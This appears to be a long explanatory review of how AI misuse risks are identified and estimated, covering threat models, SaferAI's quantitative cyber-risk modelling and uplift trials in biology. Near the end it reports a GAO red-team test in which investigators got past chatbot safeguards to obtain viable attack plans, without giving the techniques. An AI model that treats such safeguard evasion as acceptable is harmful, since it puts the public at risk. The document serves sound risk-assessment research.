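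Casper and colleagues illustrate their analysis with two hypothetical scenarios and end with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. This is unusual, because most lists of harms contain only claims that something could happen, which no later event can disprove. After an attack, readers can check the predictions to see whether Casper and colleagues understood the danger. But if the warning leads companies and governments to prevent the attack, the predictions will stay untested, much like Merton's self-defeating forecasts.

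A prediction also has to rule something out. In the interview, Casper said he thinks the kinds of harm are fairly easy to predict, because companies and government institutes already concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber risks. He also thinks a very large attack will probably involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a closed-weight model, which its developer keeps on its own computers, with poor safeguards. The second expectation would be hard to refute as stated. It mainly rules out an attack with a well-safeguarded closed model, and after an attack most people would conclude that the safeguards had been poor. To test it fairly, someone would need to write down a definition of "poorly safeguarded" beforehand.

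### Lists drafted by AI

Since most teams have little time for any of this, some researchers have had language models draft the list. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built *Farsight*, a tool for people who create AI applications by writing prompts. They first studied ten such people at Google. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms when writing a prompt, but none of the six without it said so.

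Farsight appears beside a prompt while someone writes it. It finds news reports in the AI Incident Database that resemble the application, and a language model suggests possible uses, the people each use would affect, and the harms they might suffer. The prompt's writer can edit or extend every suggestion. In the design study, participants rated AI-generated uses 4.1 on average for helpfulness and a feed of the latest AI incidents 2.4, so news reports alone may do little to stimulate people's imagination.

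In a second study, with 42 participants, people who had used Farsight became better at identifying the harms of a prompt on their own. They found the tool more useful and easier to use than existing resources, and they focused more on the people an application affects and on indirect harms. Wang and colleagues assessed the participants' lists of harms and their opinions, but did not follow applications after release to see which harms occurred.

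ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by legal risk. Herdel and colleagues prompted GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to list uses of facial recognition across 46 areas of life, such as education and border control. For each use, the model had to give the purpose, the capability involved, who would operate the system and whom it would affect. It also labeled each use as existing, upcoming or unlikely, and the researchers discarded the unlikely ones. They then used a second prompt to classify the rest under the EU AI Act as prohibited, high-risk, or limited or low risk.

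The generated list covered 96% of the uses the researchers had found in a literature review. About 12% of its entries appeared to be absent from a collection of three million papers, including checking the identities of asylum seekers and spotting illegal loggers. The researchers then ran nine user studies with a total of 12 developers and 13 legal compliance experts. The compliance experts judged 94.5% of the risk labels correct. The developers, who didn't see the labels, considered most uses only slightly risky for society, although the model had classified more than half as high-risk or prohibited.

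The 96% figure shows impressive coverage but is weak evidence of foresight. It compares the model's list with uses that people had already written about, and identifying uses is only the first step toward identifying harms. GPT-4 had probably learned from much of that writing, and facial recognition is an unusually well-studied technology. Herdel and colleagues also supplied the 46 areas because they expected the model to return only the best-known uses without them. None of their six measures compared the list with later events. Teams most need help with technologies that nobody has discussed yet, but the model would have much less to draw on for those.

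### Harms that nobody has imagined

All of these methods require a person or a model to identify the harm first. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) considers this the central limit of AI risk analysis. Doctors who worry that a new drug may damage the liver already know what liver damage is and how harmful it is, so they only have to find out how often the drug causes it. Analysts of advanced AI do not have a complete list of the events whose frequency they would need to estimate, and they cannot assign a probability to an event they have not thought of.

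People also tend to fill the gap with the past. Carpenter and colleagues call this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet, and define it as inferring future risks only from past experience. They express the consequence with a standard formula from insurance:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, each Z is the loss from one disaster, and X(t) is the total loss. An analyst who relies only on observed history would set N to zero for any kind of disaster that has never happened, and so would expect no loss from it. To do better, the analyst needs some idea of how large the losses would be, which requires some idea of what the disaster is.

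Their reply is a procedure that keeps adding to the list. They divide possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that have happened. One team writes detailed scenarios, which moves events out of the unimagined group. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each scenario is and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the estimates into summary figures, and the process starts again with what everyone has learned.

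In 2024 a federal program asked American insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary terrorist car bomb that spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the hour and the wind direction so that each insurer could work out which of its customers would be affected. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

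Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. Psychology experiments support this separation, having repeatedly found that people who imagine or explain a hypothetical event come to think it more likely. Someone who writes a vivid scenario is therefore a poor judge of its odds. Carpenter and colleagues also recommend scenarios rich in causes and possible remedies, partly because detail can expose an implausible story. The procedure could therefore lower some estimates as well as raise others.

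Not everyone trusts scenarios as a guide to policy. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, warned of the dangers of predicting AI's effects from war games, worst-case planning and science fiction, which often replace thinking in probabilities. Dark speculation partly answers this criticism by bringing probabilities back, but their quality is uncertain. An underwriter pricing the risk of the Atlanta bomb knows what the buildings are worth and how many people work in them, but has no comparable record for a new kind of AI failure, so the estimate could look more exact than it is.

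Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model in which the procedure produces better estimates than observed history alone, given certain assumptions about its costs. They concede that it can't eliminate the deeper uncertainty. Each new scenario leaves fewer events unimagined, but nobody can say how many remain. Even so, this is a better response to the objection than giving up on lists, because an analyst who refuses to speculate still faces those unknown events and also misses the ones that speculation would have identified.

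### Spectacular scenarios and ordinary ones

Teams also have to decide which possible harms deserve attention, and critics complain that they favor the spectacular ones. Casper described his own subject as one of the more dramatic ways things could change. The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion give more weight to a single disaster than to many smaller harms whose total is greater.

AI companies give far more attention to biological and chemical weapons than to guns and bombs. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges them to give conventional threats similar importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts on terrorism. According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, reported in November that its investigators had obtained viable plans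 for attacks such as bombings from four leading chatbots.

Juelich, one of Casper's co-authors on the pre-mortem, has also interviewed former members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram. They told her that the group began using AI years ago, and she reports that it now uses AI in combat and daily operations. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, likewise predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary," with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. A team that planned only for a new kind of weapon would overlook most of these uses.

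It is reasonable to spend a large share of the time on catastrophic harms, because a company can often notice and correct an ordinary harm after release but can't undo a mass killing. Ordinary harms still need some of that time, particularly since some of them are also hard to reverse once millions of people have changed their habits. A team can correct for a bias toward spectacular harms by asking everyone in a pre-mortem to describe at least one failure that involves no malicious actor and no single dramatic event.

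Experts can miss a type of harm within their own field. Researchers studying AI and terrorism, for example, wrote at length about how attackers might use the technology but very little about people who might turn violent because they opposed its spread. *Beyond Misuse*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy, describes a possible example of such violence. Someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who had backed a data center, and left a note that read "No Data Centers." No court has yet established who did it or why.

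## Breaking a misuse into steps and estimating its risk

A list of possible misuses might include "scammers could use the chatbot to send fake invoices." That is too vague for a red team to test or to use in choosing a safeguard. A threat model specifies who would do this, what they want, what they have to get right, which part the AI makes easier, what obstacles they face and what harm would follow.

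| Part of the threat model | Example: false invoices |
|---|---|
| Actor | An amateur swindler with little money who writes poor English |
| Goal | Payment from a small firm for goods it never bought |
| Required steps | The message reaches the firm, a clerk believes it, the firm approves the payment, and the money is gone before the bank can stop it |
| Step the AI changes | The clerk believes the message, because a chatbot wrote it fluently |
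| Safeguards | The chatbot's refusals, a rule that a second employee confirms new suppliers, the bank's checks on unusual transfers |
| Harm | The firm loses the money and may be unable to pay its staff |

Writing out the steps shows where the attempt usually fails. If most false invoices fail because a second employee phones the supplier, better writing will help the fraudster very little. Two of the three safeguards in this example belong to the firm and its bank, so the AI company can't judge the danger by examining only its own product.

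Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, choose the steps by working backward from the harm, and include a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. They split each step into smaller ones until an expert could give a numerical estimate for it. However, every extra detail leaves out some other route an attacker could take. Experts may also picture different routes when making their estimates, so the combined estimates may describe an attack that nobody would carry out.

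### Can it, how well, and does anyone?

Once a team has a specific misuse in mind, it can ask how likely that misuse is. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides this question into three stages: plausibility (whether the system can do it at all), performance (how well the system does it) and observed use (whether people actually use it that way).

Red-teamers test whether a misuse is plausible by trying to make the system perform it or something close to it, since a model that can design harmless chemicals may well be able to design harmful ones. One success is enough to establish plausibility. Testers may also give the model extra tools or train it for the task, because a model that fails even then is unlikely to succeed without such help. Failure is harder to interpret, since the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation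 problem, and mention a finding that models did better when the request began with "Take a deep breath." They recommend a safety margin, so that a model that falls slightly short still counts as capable.

Performance matters because a swindler won't use a chatbot that produces one usable invoice in fifty tries. Researchers can measure it with benchmarks, with experiments, or by modeling what the misuse would cost an attacker. Goldstein and Sastry describe an experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators' offices replied to the AI's letters only a few percent less often, so someone could probably fake public opinion this way. A full assessment also compares the model with tools people already have, such as search engines.

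Results from such laboratory experiments may not carry over to real attacks, and attackers may have a version of the model without safeguards. The most informative experiments are often unethical, such as giving a propaganda agency a new model to see what it does with it.

Evidence of how people use AI systems comes from companies' monitoring of their own systems, from journalists and other outside investigators, and from incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry want investigators to establish who uses a system, for what purpose and how often, because expectations about all three can be wrong. In the 1980s, for example, US analysts feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

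Observed misuse is the most direct evidence, but it covers only the people who got caught. If they differ from those who didn't, collecting more reports may even make the evidence more misleading. Such evidence also comes too late to inform the first release, and people who ignored one model may find the next one useful.

The stages overlap in practice, since a misuse that investigators discover after release gives red-teamers something new to test. The framework mostly concerns people who misuse a system, so it barely covers cases like the break-ins during the 2026 cybersecurity tests. It also estimates only how likely a misuse is, so a company that answers all three questions for the false invoices still won't know whether to expect losses of thousands of dollars or billions.

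### Multiplying the factors

Rules for advanced AI increasingly call for an estimate of harm. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop with 22 experts, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both expect developers to assess large-scale risks but leave the methods mostly undefined. Companies have tended to set capability thresholds instead, adding safeguards if a model passes a test of some dangerous skill. This approach doesn't estimate the harm, so it can't show how much the safeguards reduce it.

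SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried to fill this gap for cyberattacks. Its method multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

Some invented figures for the false invoices show how this behaves.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 20 |
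| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $4.5 million |

No factor more than doubles, but the loss grows to 1.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 4.5 times its original size. A team that examined only whether AI makes each attempt more convincing would have predicted a 50% rise. The number of actors can easily change too. According to a July 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, less sophisticated actors find it easier to mount attacks as the cost falls.

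The swindler has to succeed at every step, so the probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities of the steps. Suppose the message gets through 50% of the time, the clerk believes it 20% of the time, the firm approves the payment 40% of the time, and the money is gone before anyone can stop it 50% of the time. The probability of success is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%. How much an AI raises this total depends on which step it improves. If a chatbot raises the chance that the clerk believes the message from 20% to 30%, the total becomes 3%. If it instead perfected a step that already worked 95% of the time, the total would rise by only about a twentieth.

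The result is an average, so very different dangers can produce the same figure. An expected loss of $1 million a year could mean twenty thefts of $50,000 each year, or a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $1 billion disaster.

### SaferAI's method, step by step

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. To choose them, they combined types of attacker, target and attack, then consulted four cybersecurity experts. They favored kinds of attack that had happened before, dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and kept only scenarios where they expected AI to help the attacker. Two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, to test whether AI lets attackers go after larger ones. Choosing attacks that have happened before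 makes it easier to find numbers for the estimates, but it also continues the habit of inferring future risks from past ones.

For each scenario they listed the necessary steps, using a public catalog of attackers' aims called MITRE ATT&CK. They then estimated baseline values for all four factors, assuming AI gives attackers no real help. The figures came from police and government agencies, security companies and past cases, and many were two or three years old. An expert reviewed each baseline. To check that reviewers weren't approving everything, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and the planted errors may have been easier to spot than unintentional ones.

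Murray and colleagues then looked for a measure of AI skill to stand in for each factor. They examined more than 20 benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Neither measures the ability to deceive people, and the researchers found no suitable benchmark that does. For a scenario such as invoice fraud, the experts therefore had to guess how persuasive an AI would be from how well it solves technical puzzles.

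Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, then estimated how much AI would change each factor. A typical question was how likely a certain criminal group would be to complete a certain step with an AI that could solve puzzles up to a given difficulty. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They first worked alone, then discussed their reasons online with superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction), and finally gave a second set of estimates. One scenario required 50 such estimates from each expert, and the process could take months.

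For that reason, human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

They combined all these estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of boxes and arrows. Each box holds an uncertain quantity, such as the number of attackers, and an arrow between two boxes means that the value of one affects the likely values of the other. The benchmark scores are at the top. When an analyst enters a score, the boxes below switch to the experts' estimates for an AI of that ability, and the computer works out the total.

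The network multiplies the probabilities of steps that must all succeed. Where either of two methods would do and the attacker can try both, it uses a different rule:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

If one method has a 30% chance of working and a second, independent method has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one works is 44%. This is the sum of the two chances minus the 6% chance that both work, which the sum counts twice.

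Multiplying only the best guesses would ignore the experts' uncertainty, so Murray and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each round, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the loss. For the invoice example, one round might have 80 swindlers and a 1% success rate, while the next might have 200 swindlers and a 4% success rate. Thousands of rounds would show the average loss and how widely the calculated losses vary.

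### What the estimates showed

The results compare the baseline with attackers who had full use of the best AI available in late 2025.

| Attacker | Attack | Estimated risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Invoice fraud against small and medium-sized organizations | Higher, with the largest relative rise |
| One to three criminals | Stealing data and demanding money to keep it private | Higher |
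| One to three criminals | Stealing login details to sell | Higher |
| Professional criminal group | Overloading a company's online services | Higher |
| Professional criminal group | Ransomware against a small firm | Higher |
| Professional criminal group | Ransomware against a large firm | Lower |
| Skilled state-level team | Sabotage of a regional power utility | Higher |
| Skilled state-level team | Sabotage of a major power utility | Higher |
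| Top state unit | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Lower |

AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and a hypothetical AI that could solve everything in both benchmarks raised it significantly further. The decreases in the other two scenarios are probably weaker evidence than they look. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baselines. Some baselines included a small chance of very high values, which raised the average, so a narrower range would lower it even if AI changed nothing.

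None of the four factors dominated across all the scenarios. The same factor could be decisive in one and unimportant in another, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. If this is right, a company can't track the overall danger with a single test, such as whether its model writes better malicious code.

In the one scenario where both took part, the simulated experts gave lower totals than the human ones. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. Once these factors were multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The estimates for the other eight scenarios, which used only simulated experts, may therefore be too low, though nobody knows which group is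 closer to the truth. The humans also made mistakes. One apparently overlooked a factor's baseline and gave a figure with AI that was a third of it.

The "current" AI in these estimates is now well out of date. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the institute had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. The estimates for the hypothetical stronger AI may now be more relevant.

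### False precision

A figure such as $4.5 million looks like a measurement, even if every number behind it is a guess. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create "a false sense of precision," particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or divide up resources. It adds that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as an estimate. Murray and colleagues likewise don't claim that their method works for bias or labor market disruption. The method suits harms with an attacker, a sequence of steps and a measurable loss.

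In a comment on SaferAI's account of the work, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a reader named Fabien raised a more specific version of the objection. He suggested that describing the AI to experts and asking them directly how much damage to expect would be more accurate. If experts agree on all the narrow questions but disagree about the total, he argued, then they disagree about how to combine the answers. The organizers have settled that disagreement by choosing the formula, and most of the experts might reject their choice.

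He also thought the formula leaves out reactions that could change the answer completely. If false invoices became 4.5 times as costly, firms would presumably tighten their checks and the success rate would fall, or the profits might attract many more swindlers. The formula can't represent either reaction because it treats the four factors as independent. SaferAI's researchers agreed that the biggest drawback of their models was probably that they are static, and that relying on two benchmarks was another major weakness. The models also leave out improved defenses and the AI companies' own safeguards, and they probably underestimate rare, extreme losses.

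SaferAI replied that experts who answer one broad question may each be imagining a different attack. Narrow questions get them to consider the same thing, so any remaining disagreement is real and others can see exactly where it is. The researchers cited older studies in which breaking a question down improved the estimates, but admitted that they might lose the benefit when they combined the answers. They would like to collect estimates from both broad and narrow questions and compare them.

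Fabien's objection is strong against the totals but much weaker against the breakdown. Suppose one analyst expects AI-assisted invoice fraud to cost $2 million a year and another expects $9 million. If they have written down their factors, they may find that they disagree only about the number of attempts, and they can look for evidence on that. If both had written that AI would "significantly" increase fraud, they might never have noticed that they disagreed.

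Nuclear safety offers a precedent. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it fiercely, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor events rather than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident that same year began with such an event. The precedent only partly supports SaferAI's approach, because people who misuse AI can adapt to get around safeguards, while reactors don't.

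Numerical predictions can also be checked against events and corrected. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks that combine data theft with locking the victim's files. The researchers expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice, so its absence would count against the model. An increase would be harder to interpret, because AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly for many reasons.

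Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as judging which attacks or steps deserve attention first. But if the simulated experts underestimated some scenarios more than others, the ranking could be wrong as well as the totals.

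## Uplift: what an AI system adds to what people could already do

The loss estimates for invoice fraud and ransomware depended on experts' guesses about how much AI helps an attacker. Researchers call that help uplift, and they can measure part of it by experiment. The abstract of a RAND-led paper, reprinted in Signature Science (2026), describes uplift studies as measuring AI's effect on human performance "relative to a status quo," which is whatever people would otherwise use, such as a search engine, a textbook or an older AI model. If a chatbot scores 90% on a chemistry exam, researchers still need to know how well people do without it to tell how much uplift it provides.

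### What a sound measurement needs

The standard way to measure uplift is a randomized controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign people to a group that gets the AI system or a control group with only ordinary tools, give both groups the same task, and compare the results. If 20 of 30 people with a chatbot write a false invoice good enough to fool an accountant, but 19 of 30 people with only a search engine also manage it, the chatbot has added very little. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more capable or determined than those who don't.

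The task should include whatever usually stops a real attempt. An experiment that ends once someone has written a false invoice leaves out the second employee who phones the supplier to check it. Participants should be about as skilled and persistent as the people the company fears, since a volunteer paid by the hour may give up on a problem that a committed attacker would work on for a year. Participants also need enough time to learn how to use the AI, fail and try again.

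An uplift study should measure an outcome as close to the harm as ethics allows. Researchers can't let participants commit the crime, so they measure something earlier, such as a written plan or a safe exercise that needs similar skills. Someone then has to judge how much a gain on that measure would change the real danger. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift from AI. The forecasters associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller rise makes sense if laboratory skill is just one of the things an attacker needs.

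### Novices and experts

AI can help people succeed at something they would otherwise have failed at, do the same thing faster, or do it more often. For example, it can help a swindler with poor English write a more convincing invoice, while a professional fraudster whose invoices are already convincing may write no better but send ten times as many. An experiment that scores one invoice from each person would detect the first gain and miss the second. Both gains increase the expected loss, which rises with the number of attempts and with each attempt's chance of success.

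The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) predicts a similar split among scientists. Experts in the relevant field are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than new basic competence, while experts in neighboring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

Novices often show the larger relative gain from AI, but experts can still account for more of the added successful attacks. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of carrying out some attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and an expert's from 10% to 15%. The novice's chance grows tenfold and the expert's by half. But if 1,000 novices and ten experts try, AI adds about 0.09 expected successes among the novices and 0.5 among the experts. With a million novices, it would add about 90 among them. To estimate the added risk, an analyst therefore needs each group's starting chance and size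 as well as its relative gain.

Novices are much easier to study than experts. An organizer of a large laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), points out that expert teams are harder to recruit, that success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and that research on dangerous subjects needs closer oversight. The best evidence is therefore about novices, even though an expert may need much less help to become dangerous.

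### The biology trials

In 2024 RAND published a red-team study in which 15 small teams planned a biological attack, some using only the web and others also using a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials since 2023, lists the result as no significant uplift (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one RAND observed would occur by chance 64% of the time. With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models it tested are now several generations old.

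Company trials later began to show larger effects. The same comparison lists no significant uplift in Anthropic's 2024 trial with 30 experts, but an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025. The Opus 4 figure came without a test of statistical significance. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also criticize earlier uplift studies for testing one model at a time, often with only 8 to 10 participants.

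Two larger studies appeared in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tested novices on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which the research group Active Site tested novices in a laboratory.

| | Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | On-screen study (Zhang and colleagues) |
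|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates | 57 biology novices, 47 of them with a technical background |
| Comparison | Internet alone, or internet plus leading AI models | The same |
| Assignment | Random | Ten people alternated between the conditions; 47 worked in one each |
| Tasks | Five hands-on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence | Questions and programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks |
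| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Main outcome | Completing the three core tasks | Accuracy |

In the laboratory, the control group did slightly better. Five of its 76 members (6.6%) completed the core tasks, against four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). With only nine successes, the estimate of AI's effect is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the control rate, or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the control group's observed rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

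Most of the other measures favored AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, and a very large one is improbable for those models and users.

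AI helped far more with on-screen tasks. Accuracy rose a little over threefold, from about 5% in the control condition to over 17% with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate," but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Novices with AI beat the control condition on seven of the eight benchmarks. They also outscored experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

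### Why the laboratory and the screen disagree

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and can't easily put into words. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn more from watching someone handle cells than from reading about it.

The models also gave bad advice, and novices had trouble noticing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for one task. Participants had to choose materials, which takes only a computer, and then assemble them by hand. In the original analysis, 56 people had requested the right materials but only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, so most seemed to have failed at the manual stage. But many had also requested wrong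 materials. Only 29 people used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the manual stage could be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%. Some of the others might have failed by hand anyway. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the idea that a lack of manual skill would hold novices back however good the models became.

Novices also got less out of the models than the models could provide. In the on-screen study, AI models working alone often outscored the novices using them. Experts write benchmark questions and know which details to include, but a novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter or what to ask next. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

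Safeguards explain little of the difference. Hong and colleagues gave participants models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology content, and 89.6% of the AI users in Zhang's study gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

New models can make a trial's results out of date before they are published. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for over a year, and according to METR, four new leading models came out while it was running. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly written requests much better. Benchmarks are quicker to run but also go out of date. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the benchmarks' tasks no longer provide useful information and that recent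 gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that remain.

The organizer writing for METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using benchmarks in between. This would work for a model on its developer's computers, because the developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial shows that the model helps attackers, but it wouldn't work for a model that people have already downloaded. The age of a trial matters more when the result is reassuring. Later models rarely lose abilities, so a finding that AI helps attackers will usually remain true unless safeguards improve, while a finding that it doesn't help may stop being true with the next release.

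### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and obtained the attack plans it reported in November. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two of the chatbots produced information for a mass-casualty attack and two for an attack on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The requests triggered safeguards on all four, such as refusals or account suspensions, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible.

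GAO acknowledges that "the information wasn't new" but says the chatbots combined it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. To measure this uplift in speed, GAO would have needed people to draw up the same plans without AI, and its summary of the test describes no such group. GAO assigned the chatbots to the scenarios at random, but this only determined which product was used for which scenario.

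The test therefore establishes plausibility, the first stage in Goldstein and Sastry's framework, and shows that these safeguards could fail against a persistent user. It can't show how long someone with a search engine would have taken, or whether their plan would have been worse. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and professional investigators may be better than most attackers at getting what they want from a chatbot.

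GAO's test measured something closer to actual harm than the biology trials did, because a conventional attack generally needs less manual skill than making a virus, so a good plan may take an attacker further. But a lack of information may not be what prevents most conventional attacks. An attacker also has to obtain materials, avoid attention and go through with the attack, and the test measured none of these.

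GAO could fill much of the gap with a second test. It could ask investigators of similar skill to plan the same kinds of attack, giving half of the investigators chatbots and the other half only a search engine. It could then record how long each plan took and have experts score the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If both groups produced equally good plans in similar times, the first test would be evidence of weak safeguards but not of much uplift.

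### If the information is available anyway

People who think the danger is exaggerated often argue that attackers could get the same information without a new AI system, from books, websites or other AI models. They conclude that the new system adds very little risk because it barely changes what attackers can do.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this reasoning into a method for assessing models that anyone can download. They call the danger a model adds beyond that of existing technology its marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out the method's six steps, which the false invoices can illustrate.

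| Step | Question about the false invoices |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat model | Who would use a downloadable model to defraud small firms, and how? |
| Analyze the existing risk | How much do firms lose to such fraud without the model? |
| Analyze existing defenses | How many attempts do payment checks and banks already stop? |
| Give evidence of the marginal risk | Do swindlers with the model succeed or try more often than those with other tools? |
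| Assess how hard the added risk is to defend against | Would phoning every new supplier be enough? |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Would swindlers adapt, and how good will the next model be? |

Kapoor and colleagues found that marginal risk was low in some cases, but judged the research on others, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, too limited to tell. People who make the popular argument skip the fourth step, because they assume that if the information is already available, attackers would do equally well without the model.

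People who can find information may still lack help using it. A website can explain a procedure, but it can't use a reader's description of a failed attempt to suggest what went wrong. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* describes conversations in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a hazardous laboratory procedure, and concludes that such models can already guide motivated users toward developing biological weapons. The conversations are evidence only of what the models can explain, since RAND's argument doesn't rest on a trial in which novices followed the guidance. Hong's participants had similar help from newer models and gained little.

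Researchers can test whether people would find and combine the information without AI. Zhang's control participants could use the whole internet but got only about 5% of answers right. On the one benchmark where AI gave no advantage, both groups received the key scientific paper at the start. The control group scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534, which Zhang and colleagues count as similar. They suggest that AI's advantage disappeared because nobody had to find the paper. If so, a good part of the uplift on other tasks may have come from finding the right source, which counts as no help at all under the popular argument. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this benchmark and some models refused to answer.

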